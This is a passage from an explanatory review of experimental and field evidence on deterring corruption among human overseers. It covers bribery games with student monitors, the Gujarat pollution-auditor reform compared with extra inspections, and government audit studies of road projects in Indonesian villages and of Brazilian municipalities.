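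A comparison across the two halves is more informative. The four groups with increased penalties all gave monitors the same expected loss from lying, whether through frequent checks and low wages or through rarer checks and high wages. Monitors accepted bribes in 23.1% of rounds when detection was 3/4 and in 31.6% when it was 3/8. Among the groups with raised wages, the figures were 28.3% with detection at 1/2 and 36.5% at 1/4. Both differences are statistically significant. For the same expected penalty, then, frequent checks kept more monitors honest. (The two starting groups went the other way, but not significantly.)

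More detection also worked faster than higher wages. When the chance of detection rose from 1/2 to 3/4, fewer employees broke the rule from the first rounds onwards. Higher wages had no visible effect at first and reduced violations only over later rounds, presumably because employees couldn't see the wages and had to learn from refused bribes. Employees also learned from accepted bribes. The odds that an employee would break the rule at least doubled if the monitor had accepted a bribe in the previous round.

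The theory predicted violations in every round at the two starting points and none in the other four groups, but the actual rates were all between 48% and 60%. Most students dislike risk, which could explain why some of them obeyed the rule when breaking it paid. The size of the incentives probably matters too. At the starting points, an offer of 15 was enough to bribe every monitor and left the employee 5 units better off. In the other groups, bribing every monitor cost 22.5, more than the violation was worth. But an employee could still violate the rule, offer one unit and roughly break even, because half of the monitors had no wage to lose.

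One unit was worth 5 Singapore cents. For an employee who chose the best bribe, the choice between breaking and obeying the rule was therefore worth at most 25 cents a round, and only two rounds in each role counted towards the student's pay. With so little money at stake, it isn't surprising that behaviour changed much less than the theory predicted.

The study is a June 2022 working paper that does not seem to have come out in a journal since. Jing (2022) examines the same question in the first essay of a doctoral thesis, *Essays on information structure and economic activities*.

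### Likely penalties and harsh ones

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether officials respond more to likely penalties or to severe ones. Barr, Lindelow and Serneels (2009) studied people who played providers of a public service and could keep some of the benefits meant for others. Boly and Gillanders (2018) report in *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality* that a 44% increase in the probability of detection went with a 27% fall in what these providers stole. Higher wages made little difference. Jing and Riyanto think this is because providers who were caught kept their wages and lost only what they had stolen. If so, the experiment shows that a wage does not deter theft when the official can't lose it, but provides little evidence about wages that officials could lose.

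*On Monetary and Non-Monetary Interventions to Combat Corruption* (Banerjee and Mitra, 2017) compared a low chance of detection and a high fine with a high chance of detection and a low fine, keeping the expected penalty the same. According to Jing and Riyanto, officials with a 20% chance of paying the high fine demanded bribes less often and asked for smaller amounts, while a 40% chance of paying the low fine had no significant effect.

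This is the opposite of the Singapore result. Jing and Riyanto object that Banerjee and Mitra's control group faced no detection, so a comparison with that group mixes the effect of having any penalty with the effect of its size. But the objection doesn't apply to the comparison between the two fines, where the high fine worked better. The games also differ in that Banerjee and Mitra's officials demanded money from citizens, whereas the Singapore monitors could only accept or refuse what an employee offered. The person who starts a corrupt deal may weigh the risks differently from the person who goes along with it.

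Armantier and Boly (2011) ran an experiment in Burkina Faso in which people grading exam papers decided whether to accept a bribe and whether to pass the paper that came with it. Higher wages and a higher chance of punishment both had mixed effects. Jing and Riyanto point out that graders were penalized for inaccurate grading, not for taking the money. A grader could therefore keep the bribe and fail the paper without risking punishment.

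Van Veldhuizen's *The influence of wages on public officials' corruptibility* reports a large effect of wages in a game where a corrupt decision helped the briber and hurt a charity. Experienced officials on low wages accepted 91% of bribes, and higher wages made them much less corruptible. Schulze and Frank (2003), however, found no significant effect of higher wages. Together, these results give some support for paying overseers well, but none for relying on pay alone.

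Rare checks can also work if the loss is large enough. Boly and Gillanders describe an experiment by Abbink and colleagues (2002) in which players caught taking part in bribery had to leave without any payment. The chance of being caught was only 0.3%, but the threat still reduced bribery significantly. By contrast, in an experiment by Serra (2012), a 4% chance of detection did little to reduce bribery unless players in the role of citizens could also report officials. Serra offers several explanations, including that officials feared the citizens' disapproval and that they overestimated the risk of punishment.

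Schulze and Frank found that a badly designed check can make matters worse. In their experiment, the chance of detection rose with the size of the bribe, from zero for the smallest to 67% for the two largest. Fewer people took the largest bribes, but the average bribe went up, and only 0.9% of people refused every bribe, compared with 9.4% when nobody was checking. The researchers' explanation is that monitoring gave people a reason to calculate, when some would otherwise have simply been honest.

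Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. Boly and Gillanders mention an experiment by Schikora (2011) in which requiring two officials to decide together, known as the "four-eyes principle", increased corruption. Makowsky and Wang (2015) found that embezzlement got worse when an organisation had more tiers. In an experiment by Abbink (2004), moving officials between posts helped because it gave them less chance to build a relationship of mutual favours with bribers. These results matter for re-checks, which are useful only if the second overseer doesn't join the corrupt deal.

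Researchers tell students in a laboratory the exact probability of detection, but people outside it have to guess. The anti-corruption research programme GI ACE reports on an international experiment on laws against bribing officials abroad, including an American law against foreign officials who demand bribes. Its researchers concluded that such laws deter only if the authorities widely publicise their enforcement. A regulator that re-checks half of all reports but tells nobody may get no more deterrence than one that re-checks a few.

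### The giver, the taker and who reports whom

Penalties can fall on the person who pays a bribe, the person who takes it, or both. The best choice depends on whether the payer was entitled to what the bribe buys. A collusive bribe is for something the payer has no right to, such as a clean report on an unsafe product. If an inspector refuses to certify a safe product until the manufacturer pays, the payment is a harassment bribe, because the manufacturer was already entitled to the certificate.

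The economist Kaushik Basu proposed in 2011 that paying a harassment bribe should be legal, while taking one should remain a crime. Suppose an official demands 10 for a licence that an applicant has earned, and the law fines both of them 30. Once the applicant has paid, reporting the official would cost him 30 and at best get his 10 back, so he stays silent, and the official knows he will. If the law fined only the official and returned the bribe, the applicant would gain 10 by reporting. An official who expected this would not ask for the bribe.

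The proposal deters misconduct by giving the person with the best evidence a reason to come forward, which raises the chance of detection. But someone who needs the same official again next year may prefer losing the 10 to reporting the official.

In a 2014 laboratory experiment, Abbink and colleagues tested whether punishing only the official reduces harassment bribes. Boly and Gillanders report that it can, but that the effect is smaller when the official can retaliate against a citizen who reports the bribe.

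Punishing the payer more lightly than the official can backfire when bribes are collusive. Somebody who pays for an undeserved favour can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing. Christoph Engel and colleagues (2016) found that officials who had accepted a bribe were more likely to deliver the favour when the payer faced the lighter penalty. The payer could then credibly threaten to report the official, since he would lose little by doing so and the official would lose a lot. With equal penalties, reporting would have hurt both sides, so the official could have ignored the threat.

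This is a reason not to penalize a firm only lightly when it has paid an overseer for a false report. A firm that faced only a small penalty could bribe the overseer and then use the bribe to control the overseer.

Applying different rules to harassment and collusion requires someone to tell them apart. Lambsdorff, Grubiak and Werner (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation vs. Corruption?*, note that business people often claim that an official extorted a payment from them, and that in most cases nobody can establish whether they were seeking an undeserved advantage. A law that excused victims of harassment would give every briber a reason to claim that they had been harassed.

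Unequal penalties also fail if the law is lenient to the wrong people. In *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption*, Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2026) use a model and prosecution data to study a 1997 Chinese reform that made the penalties for some forms of bribery more unequal. They show that leniency for both the giver and the taker can backfire by weakening the incentive to report. Each side reports partly for fear that the other will report first, and that fear is weaker if both expect mild treatment.

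In *Is transparency a blessing or a curse?*, Engel and Zamir (2024) used the same logic to study retaliation against honest officials. They recruited 558 people online to play citizens and tax officials. A citizen could pay a tax or evade it. If she evaded it, the official could spend some of his own money to have her penalised. If she paid, he could steal the proceeds. In one version of the game, citizens could report a theft, or pay to make an official who had penalised them lose money. In the other version, the official was anonymous and citizens could do neither.

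In Engel and Zamir's game, 66% of officials stole the tax money when they were anonymous, compared with 33% when citizens could act against them. Only 17% of citizens retaliated against an official who had penalised them. Engel and Zamir conclude that, within the game, unsupervised officials did much more harm than retaliation did.

The result might not hold for an overseer with a single large client. Citizens in the game had to pay to retaliate, and only the citizen could monitor the official. A firm that meets the same overseer every year can build a reputation for punishing unfavourable reports, and might do so just by hiring someone else. Engel and Zamir stress that the sizes of the gains and costs might matter and that they tested only one set of values.

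### Officials who set their own detection probability

Officials often decide how closely to watch other officials. Boly and Gillanders studied this choice with 262 participants in Nairobi, mostly students. In each round, an Official A and an Official B each received a salary of 1,140 units and a fund of 2,280 for social projects. A could take either 760 units or nothing from his fund. B saw what A had done and could then take any amount from her own fund. The researchers doubled whatever the officials left and gave it to charities.

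In two versions of the game, A also chose the detection probability, from zero to 30%, at no cost. An official caught stealing lost the salary and the stolen money. The rule applied only to B in one version and to both A and B in the other. A third group played under a fixed 30% probability, and a fourth played without any detection.

Officials chose a lower detection probability when the rule also applied to them. This was expected of those who were stealing, but officials who took nothing in that round did the same. Honest officials did not choose a higher probability than corrupt ones. Still, officials on average chose a probability above zero even when it put their own money at risk.

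Part of the explanation may be that theft remained profitable even with checks in place. With detection at 30%, an A who stole would keep 1,900 units seven times out of ten, or 1,330 on average, compared with 1,140 for staying honest. Detection would have had to exceed 40% to make honesty more profitable, and the rules did not let A set it that high. A corrupt official could therefore set up a respectable-looking system of checks and still gain from stealing.

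The power to set the detection probability seems in itself to have increased theft. Officials in A's position stole in 74% of rounds when they set the probability, whether or not it applied to them, compared with 57% when there was no detection and 60% when the researchers fixed the probability at 30%. Officials exempt from the rule stole more often than those in the game without detection, even though neither group could be caught. Boly and Gillanders suggest that having power led people to put more weight on their own interests.

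Boly, Gillanders and Miettinen (2016), in *Deterrence, peer effect, and legitimacy in anti-corruption policy-making*, analysed what Official B did in the same experiment. B was less likely to steal when A had been honest and when A had chosen a higher detection probability. When the rule applied to both officials, a higher detection probability deterred B only if the A who chose it was honest. If A was corrupt, it made no difference, even though B faced the same risk of losing the same money. Boly and colleagues attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, because people don't respect a rule when the person who set it breaks it.

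This pattern did not appear when A was exempt from the rule, and the statistical evidence for it is somewhat weak. When the data from both versions are combined and the analysis accounts for the example that an honest A sets, the effect of detection doesn't differ significantly between honest and corrupt choosers. B also stole about as often when the detection probability was fixed at 30% (79% of rounds) as when there was no chance of detection (78%). The deterrent effect appears only when a fellow player chose the probability, so B may have been responding to what the choice revealed about A as well as to the risk.

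Boly and colleagues conclude that when a corrupt government's rule-maker is corrupt and subject to the rule, a given probability of detection deters more if an outsider imposes it than if the rule-maker chooses it. An honest rule-maker bound by the rule may do better than an outsider. An association of overseers that drafted its own rules on re-checks would be in a similar position to the rule-maker, and both analyses suggest looking at its members' conduct before trusting the rules.

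### Fewer bribes, but no better decisions

A penalty may stop overseers from taking money but not improve what they report. Lambsdorff and colleagues found this in an experiment with 250 people at two German universities. A player called the Estimator saw a picture for six seconds and guessed how many objects it showed. An Auditor saw the picture for 30 seconds and decided whether the guess earned a prize. She was instructed to award it if the guess was within five of the true number, and her decision didn't affect her pay.

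Before guessing, the Estimator divided 20 units of money between himself and the Auditor. If she rejected his division, she received 8 and he kept 12. A large payment could be an attempt to buy an undeserved prize, or a precaution by an Estimator who feared she would be too strict. Nobody had to mention a bribe, and an Auditor could favour a generous Estimator while sincerely believing that his guess was good.

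In the version with a penalty, the Auditor lost 8 units if a review found that she had accepted more than 8. A review took place at random a quarter of the time, and either player could also order one for a small fee. The penalty made Auditors significantly less likely to accept large payments, but it did not reduce their overall number of mistakes in awarding the prize.

The average combines two opposite reactions. After the penalty was introduced, some Auditors became less careful and more easily swayed by money, while others followed the award rule more closely. Lambsdorff and colleagues relate the first reaction to research on how penalties can weaken people's own motivation to do a job well, and the second to research on how the law reminds people of their duties.

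Penalties also had less misconduct to correct than one might assume. Without any penalty, Auditors gave the prize for 61% of the guesses that deserved it and 22% of those that didn't. The quality of the guess influenced their decisions far more than the money did. Many of their mistakes were presumably honest misjudgments of the picture, which a penalty for taking bribes could not have prevented.

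The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. In the German experiment, an Auditor lost money for accepting a payment but not for making a wrong decision. In Singapore, monitors lost their wages for false reports, and false reports became rarer when detection was likely. The German result therefore suggests that a ban on gifts is a poor substitute for checking the reports themselves, but it doesn't prove that penalties can't improve an overseer's work.

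Lambsdorff and colleagues conclude that managers of public officials should worry less about bribes and more about preserving officials' motivation, for instance by giving them autonomy. They cite one study, by Galeotti and colleagues (2021), of how checking can spread dishonesty to other areas. The researchers pretended to find a banknote near passengers getting off public transport and asked whether it was theirs. Passengers whose tickets had just been checked were more likely to claim it falsely.

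How people react to a penalty may depend on who gains from it. Nosenzo and colleagues (2022) found that punishment weakened good behaviour when the punisher profited and strengthened it when the punishment served others. This is another argument against letting enforcers keep the fines they impose.

### Students playing for small sums

Most of these participants were students, and they earned little. The Singapore students averaged S$14 for an hour, and the German students about €13 or €14. The payments in Nairobi meant more to the participants. They received 400 Kenyan shillings for taking part and typically another 150 to 300 from the game, and 40% of those playing Official A reported a monthly income below 5,000 shillings.

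Students may also fear different things than the people a law is meant to deter. Jing and Riyanto describe an experiment by Block and Gerety (1995) in which students and prisoners faced the same choices. The students responded more to severe penalties, while the prisoners responded more to likely ones. None of the experiments here shows which group professional overseers resemble more.

The effect of raising the chance of detection also depends on how much people were already cheating. Boly and Gillanders mention a tax experiment by Gërxhani and Schram (2006) that raised the chance of an audit from about 17% to 50%. Tax evasion fell from 58% to 39% in the Netherlands but barely changed in Albania, from 11% to 10%, because participants there were already paying.

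Some evidence suggests that laboratory results on bribery carry over to real settings. Armantier and Boly (2013) compared a field experiment in Burkina Faso with laboratory versions there and in Canada. Without monitoring, 48.5% of laboratory participants in Burkina Faso and 66.7% of those in Canada accepted a bribe. Despite this difference, Boly and Gillanders say the results support the use of laboratory experiments, and they would like to see more such comparisons. They argue that researchers should expect laboratory experiments to show the direction of an effect, not its size.

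By that standard, the experiments give reason to think that a higher chance of detection makes overseers more honest, at least when detection is already fairly likely. They give weaker reason to think that the people being overseen then behave better. They give no basis for saying that a detection probability of 1/2 is enough to deter misconduct by an auditing firm, which could lose its licence and future clients as well as a day's pay.

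The Singapore game also made the monitor's job much easier than a real overseer's. Monitors always saw what the employee had done, without any effort, so any false report had to be deliberate. The students' choices are therefore evidence about collusion, but not about how penalties affect an overseer who might skip the work, or do it properly and still get the answer wrong.

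## What happened when Gujarat checked its pollution auditors?

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, unlike the monitors in Singapore, could write a report without having looked at anything, and many apparently did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's regulator changed how some industrial plants got their audits. They then measured the accuracy of the reports and the plants' pollution.

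The same researchers ran a second experiment at the same time, in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. Some plants got both changes and some got neither, so the two experiments allow a rough comparison between checking the auditors and checking the plants themselves.

### Audits that cost less than the tests

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year and send the auditor's report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor had to visit in three different seasons, for about a day each time, and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke.

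Under the rules, auditors had a lot to lose by filing a false report, but they were unlikely to be caught because there was very little oversight of their actual work. The regulator could revoke the certificate of an auditor that filed a false report and void its reports for other plants. It also had to recertify audit teams every two years, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

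Plants in the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, an auditor could hardly make a profit without leaving out some tests. The regulator thought the audits were useless and gave them only a formal review. Industry then went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the reports, and lost.

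To find out how inaccurate the reports were, engineers made unannounced visits to plants in the old system and repeated the auditors' measurements. These are the results for particles in boiler smoke:

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

The engineers' readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did. If the auditors had been honest and plants were cleaning up only as much as they had to, or the government had set a limit that most plants could barely meet, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Across all pollutants, the re-checks found 56% of readings within the limit, and the auditors reported compliance for another 29% that were over it.

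Some of that gap may not have been the auditors' fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. However, the engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which staged visits can't explain. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure. An auditor bribed to protect a dirty plant would have no reason to make a clean one look dirtier, so the missing low readings point to shirking.

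The hope of repeat business probably also made auditors lenient. Plants could shop around for a favourable auditor, so a reputation for leniency was valuable. But in a separate article, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one.

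In the new system, each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random, instead of choosing its own. The researchers paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.

Auditors knew that engineers had a 20% chance of re-checking each reading, but not which readings they would re-check. The engineers came from independent colleges that audited a different class of plant, so they would never audit the plants in the study. Half of the re-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.

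In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same. Auditors in the bottom quarter thus earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) less per audit than those in the top half. In the first year, inaccuracy had no stated penalty, although auditors might have worried about losing their certificates or not getting work in the second year.

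A re-check did not expose the plant to a penalty in the same way. At the end of the first year, the regulator received only summaries of the auditors' accuracy, which contained too little information to punish any particular plant. This resembles the case in Ortner and Chassang's model where only the overseer loses from a re-check.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they expected each to support the others. Without re-checks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fees or passed some of the money back to their clients. Even with re-checks, auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still have needed to please the plants to get hired again. Randomly assigned auditors couldn't have afforded to do the tests if their fees were too low.

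The main results can't separate the effects of the four changes, so they don't show how much re-checks or penalties would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each change on a separate group of plants.

### The same auditors, under two sets of rules

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some suspicious reporting remained. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors in the new system still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 14% in that range.

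Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). They compared each firm's reports under the new rules with its own reports under the old ones. Readings from plants in the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance across all auditors, and 18 points less likely within the same firm.

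So the same firms were stricter with some clients than with others, depending on which rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked by selecting honest firms. It also counts against the idea that auditors behaved better because they had more money or knew researchers were studying them, since either should have affected all of a firm's work.

The test has limits. A firm could employ several teams, and it might have sent its most careful people to the plants where engineers were likely to follow. The result is also less certain when the researchers compare auditors' readings directly with the re-checks. Within the same firm, reported pollution moved 0.15 standard deviations closer to the engineers' figures, but a change that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.)

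Re-checks may also work without the rest of the package. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers visited old-system plants, whose auditors hadn't expected any re-checks. Audit firms with a recently re-checked client then reported more accurately at old-system plants. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that re-checks were possible there too. These plants still chose and paid their auditors, who received no bonus for accuracy. But the researchers call the evidence tentative, and their choice of which old-system plants to visit was not entirely random.

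### What the accuracy pay may have added

Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, so a sudden change at that point could show its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, and then continued to fall. At plants in the old system, reported pollution stayed roughly flat. Since auditors had been reporting too little pollution, the jump probably means their reports became more accurate.

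This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's, because no comparable group went through the second year of the new system without accuracy pay. The researchers had to assume that reports would otherwise have followed a smooth trend. At the same time, they also reassigned auditors and applied the pay formula to the first year's readings to show each auditor how accuracy was measured. Learning that their work had been scored might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

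Auditors in the new system had also reported more pollution from the first season, before anyone announced a financial penalty. The prospect of a re-check alone may have deterred some false reports, but these auditors were already randomly assigned and paid higher fees, which could also explain the increase.

The higher fee might also have made the work worth keeping, like Becker and Stigler's wage premium, but the premium can't have been large for most auditors. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that doing the tests properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. The arrangement was also due to end after two years. If fear of losing income kept auditors honest, they were probably worried mainly about losing their certificates.

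### The plants that cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers ran an independent survey of pollution at plants in both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

For example, the re-checks measured biochemical oxygen demand, which is how much oxygen waste will use up in a river. At plants that released their wastewater without further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. If it fell by the same 0.21 standard deviations, the reduction would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave an average plant far above the limit.

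Most of the reduction came from wastewater, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up a lot without necessarily meeting the legal limit, while most others did not change.

One explanation is that the regulator was much more likely to threaten the worst polluters with severe penalties. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than 10 times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Plants with lower readings could therefore expect to get away with an honest report, and, as the theory predicts, making auditors honest had little effect on them.

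The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few old-system plants with extremely high readings account for much of it. Capping the highest 0.5% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the highest 1% lowers it to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

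Plants could also avoid an honest auditor by not filing a report. About 30% of the plants in the new system filed none in a given year, although the regulator could close a plant for this. Some had shut down or claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them, but others seem to have risked closure.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers started colluding with the auditors. The regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a project summary from the International Growth Centre, which helped fund the research.

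### Twice as many inspections

The second experiment increased direct audits by giving extra inspections to a randomly chosen half of 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. The project hired engineers and scientists who had recently retired from the regulator to inspect the plants in teams of two. This roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year to four, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on both experiments for a research funder.

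The extra inspections found violations, and the regulator sent more citations and threats of closure. But *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports only a slight increase in the plants' compliance. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the share of readings within the limit rose by 3.7 percentage points from 61.4%. An increase this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the inspections had no effect. Average pollution fell by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change.

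One possible reason is that inspections did not quickly or reliably lead to punishment. The supplement gives the example of a plant that the regulator inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, failed to satisfy the inspectors, and received a second closure order in May. It then changed its production process, and the regulator let it reopen in June. Most plants never faced anything like this. When the regulator could have taken another step against a plant, it left the plant alone about 83% of the time.

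Shortly before the final measurements, the regulator sent some plants a letter reminding them of their pollution limits. The letter had no detectable effect, which suggests that ignorance of the rules wasn't the problem.

The researchers' main explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally concentrates on plants it expects to be dirty. Half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it suspects most might get ten. The experiment instead required it to assign the extra inspections at random. Simulations in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

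The regulator did better than chance at choosing which plants to inspect. In the year after the experiment, plants that the researchers had found to be more than five times over the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than plants within it. The regulator had never seen those readings, so its staff must have had other ways of spotting heavy polluters. Even so, the researchers judged its information to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Accurate audit reports are one way to get better information.

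### How fair is the comparison?

The researchers randomised the extra inspections separately within each part of the audit experiment. Of the 473 plants that needed audits, 120 got neither change, 120 got only the extra inspections, 116 got only the new audit system, and 117 got both. The estimates in the next table come from Duflo and colleagues' supplement and also draw on the 487 plants that didn't need audits.

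| | Readings within the legal limit | Readings below ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 61.4% | 97.5% |
| Extra inspections only | +3.7 points | No change |
| New audit system only | +2.9 points | +1.7 points |
| Both | +2.9 points | +0.6 points |

Inspections appear slightly ahead in the first column, but each of the two separate effects has a margin of error of four or five points, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The result in the second column fits the earlier finding that honest audits mainly affected the worst polluters, but it too is only weakly significant.

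Plants that got both changes also did no better than plants that got one. The two changes may be substitutes, since a regulator that already has honest reports may gain less from another visit. The result might also be chance, because the estimate of how the two changes interact is even less precise than the others.

The audit reform looks better on average pollution, which fell by 0.21 standard deviations, against 0.02 for inspections. But these figures come from different samples and scale pollution slightly differently. If the two estimates are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the gap would be smaller if extreme readings were capped. The results favour the audit reform but don't show that it worked better.

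Even a precise estimate of the difference would not have settled whether penalties for overseers deter more than direct audits. The audit reform also changed who chose the auditors and who paid them, and either change might have caused most of its effect. The extra inspections were random, which made them less effective than the regulator could have made them. If targeted visits really are three times as effective, a fair comparison would have let the regulator choose where to send its extra inspectors.

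The two reforms also had different starting points. The regulator learned almost nothing from the old audits, so there was a lot to gain from fixing them. Inspectors were already visiting about twice a year, so another two visits may have added little to what they knew.

Plants in the new audit system still faced the usual inspections. They had reason to fear an honest audit report only because the regulator was known to cut off electricity to the worst offenders. The experiment therefore shows what better auditors can add when a regulator already punishes serious violations.

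The inspectors were also overseers, and Duflo and colleagues allow for plants bribing them in their model of how plants respond to inspections. The second experiment changed how often inspectors visited, but not what they stood to lose by filing a false report.

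## Do audits of officials work better than audits of citizens and firms?

Most field studies of deterrence cover only one kind of check, so comparing audits of officials with audits of firms means comparing studies from different countries. Gujarat, however, tried two reforms on the same group of plants.

Some officials are overseers, such as the inspectors who visit restaurants in Florida. But the officials in the best-known audit studies build roads, buy hospital supplies or run towns, and government auditors oversee them. An audit of a mayor is therefore a direct audit, like an inspection of a factory. Its success is only weak evidence about what would happen if someone re-checked the auditors.

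### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than the village government normally spent in a year. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money.

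The state audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts and had the agency audit all 283 study villages in them. These villages learned about the audit after winning the money but before they started building.

Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threat was embarrassment. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money might have to return it in public. The village could also miss out on future grants.

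Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each road, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and used local prices and wages to estimate what it had cost to build. He then compared this estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some material is lost without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, so the researchers built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

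In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and it falls from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8 in one of Olken's alternative calculations. The evidence is stronger when he adds culverts, retaining walls and other small works, with a reduction of about 9 points whichever calculation he used.

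The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to deter misconduct. Auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction and the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements, but Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. He followed each village through only one project, so his results can't show whether the villages would have stayed more honest a few years later.

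Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited, probably because officials could still escape punishment. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept their daily expense ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked some receipts. Such findings could make an official uncomfortable, but they couldn't prove theft.

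The audits also worked better on people with more to lose. Olken's estimates suggest that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

Some officials may have switched to a kind of favour that the auditors didn't look for. Villages that expected an audit gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site, but not who got the jobs. Olken also considers the possibility that relatives were better or more reliable workers.

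Olken had been concerned that extra audits would only lead village officials to share the stolen money with the auditors. That can't have happened everywhere, because less money went missing. The auditors' ratings also broadly agreed with those of his engineers, and villages whose paperwork the auditors rated higher had less money missing. He concludes that the auditors were not completely corrupt. But he didn't vary what an auditor stood to lose, so his experiment can't show what kept them fairly honest.

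Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing spending was small and could easily have been due to chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Olken suggests that villagers had a strong reason to check what workers got paid, whereas each of them could leave checking the rocks to someone else.

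Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data and found that monitoring by villagers greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in villages with one. In Gujarat too, plants that got both reforms did no better than plants that got one. If a second check often adds little, the value of any check depends on which others are already in place.

### Mayors in Brazil

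Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. The federal audit office (CGU) sends a team of 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks to examine how the local government has spent federal money. The CGU publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police, the courts and the local council. The auditors get their jobs through a competitive exam, earn high salaries and work in teams, all of which should make them harder to bribe.

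By February 2015, the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which had been audited more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared these repeat cases with municipalities drawn for their first audit in the same lottery. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, such as rigged contracts and payments to firms that existed only on paper, in the municipalities that had been audited before.

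Mismanagement, such as badly stored food or improperly completed forms, did not change measurably. An earlier audit apparently deterred deliberate wrongdoing without making local governments more competent.

Municipalities that had already been audited had the same chance as others of being audited in the next lottery, so a past audit didn't change a mayor's actual risk. Avis and colleagues think it could still deter mayors because they didn't know how high that risk was. The number of lotteries varied between one and seven a year, depending on the federal budget, and the chance of an audit over a mayor's four-year term ranged from 8.6% in one state to 26.4% in another. A mayor who had been through an audit, or whose predecessor had, might reasonably have expected another.

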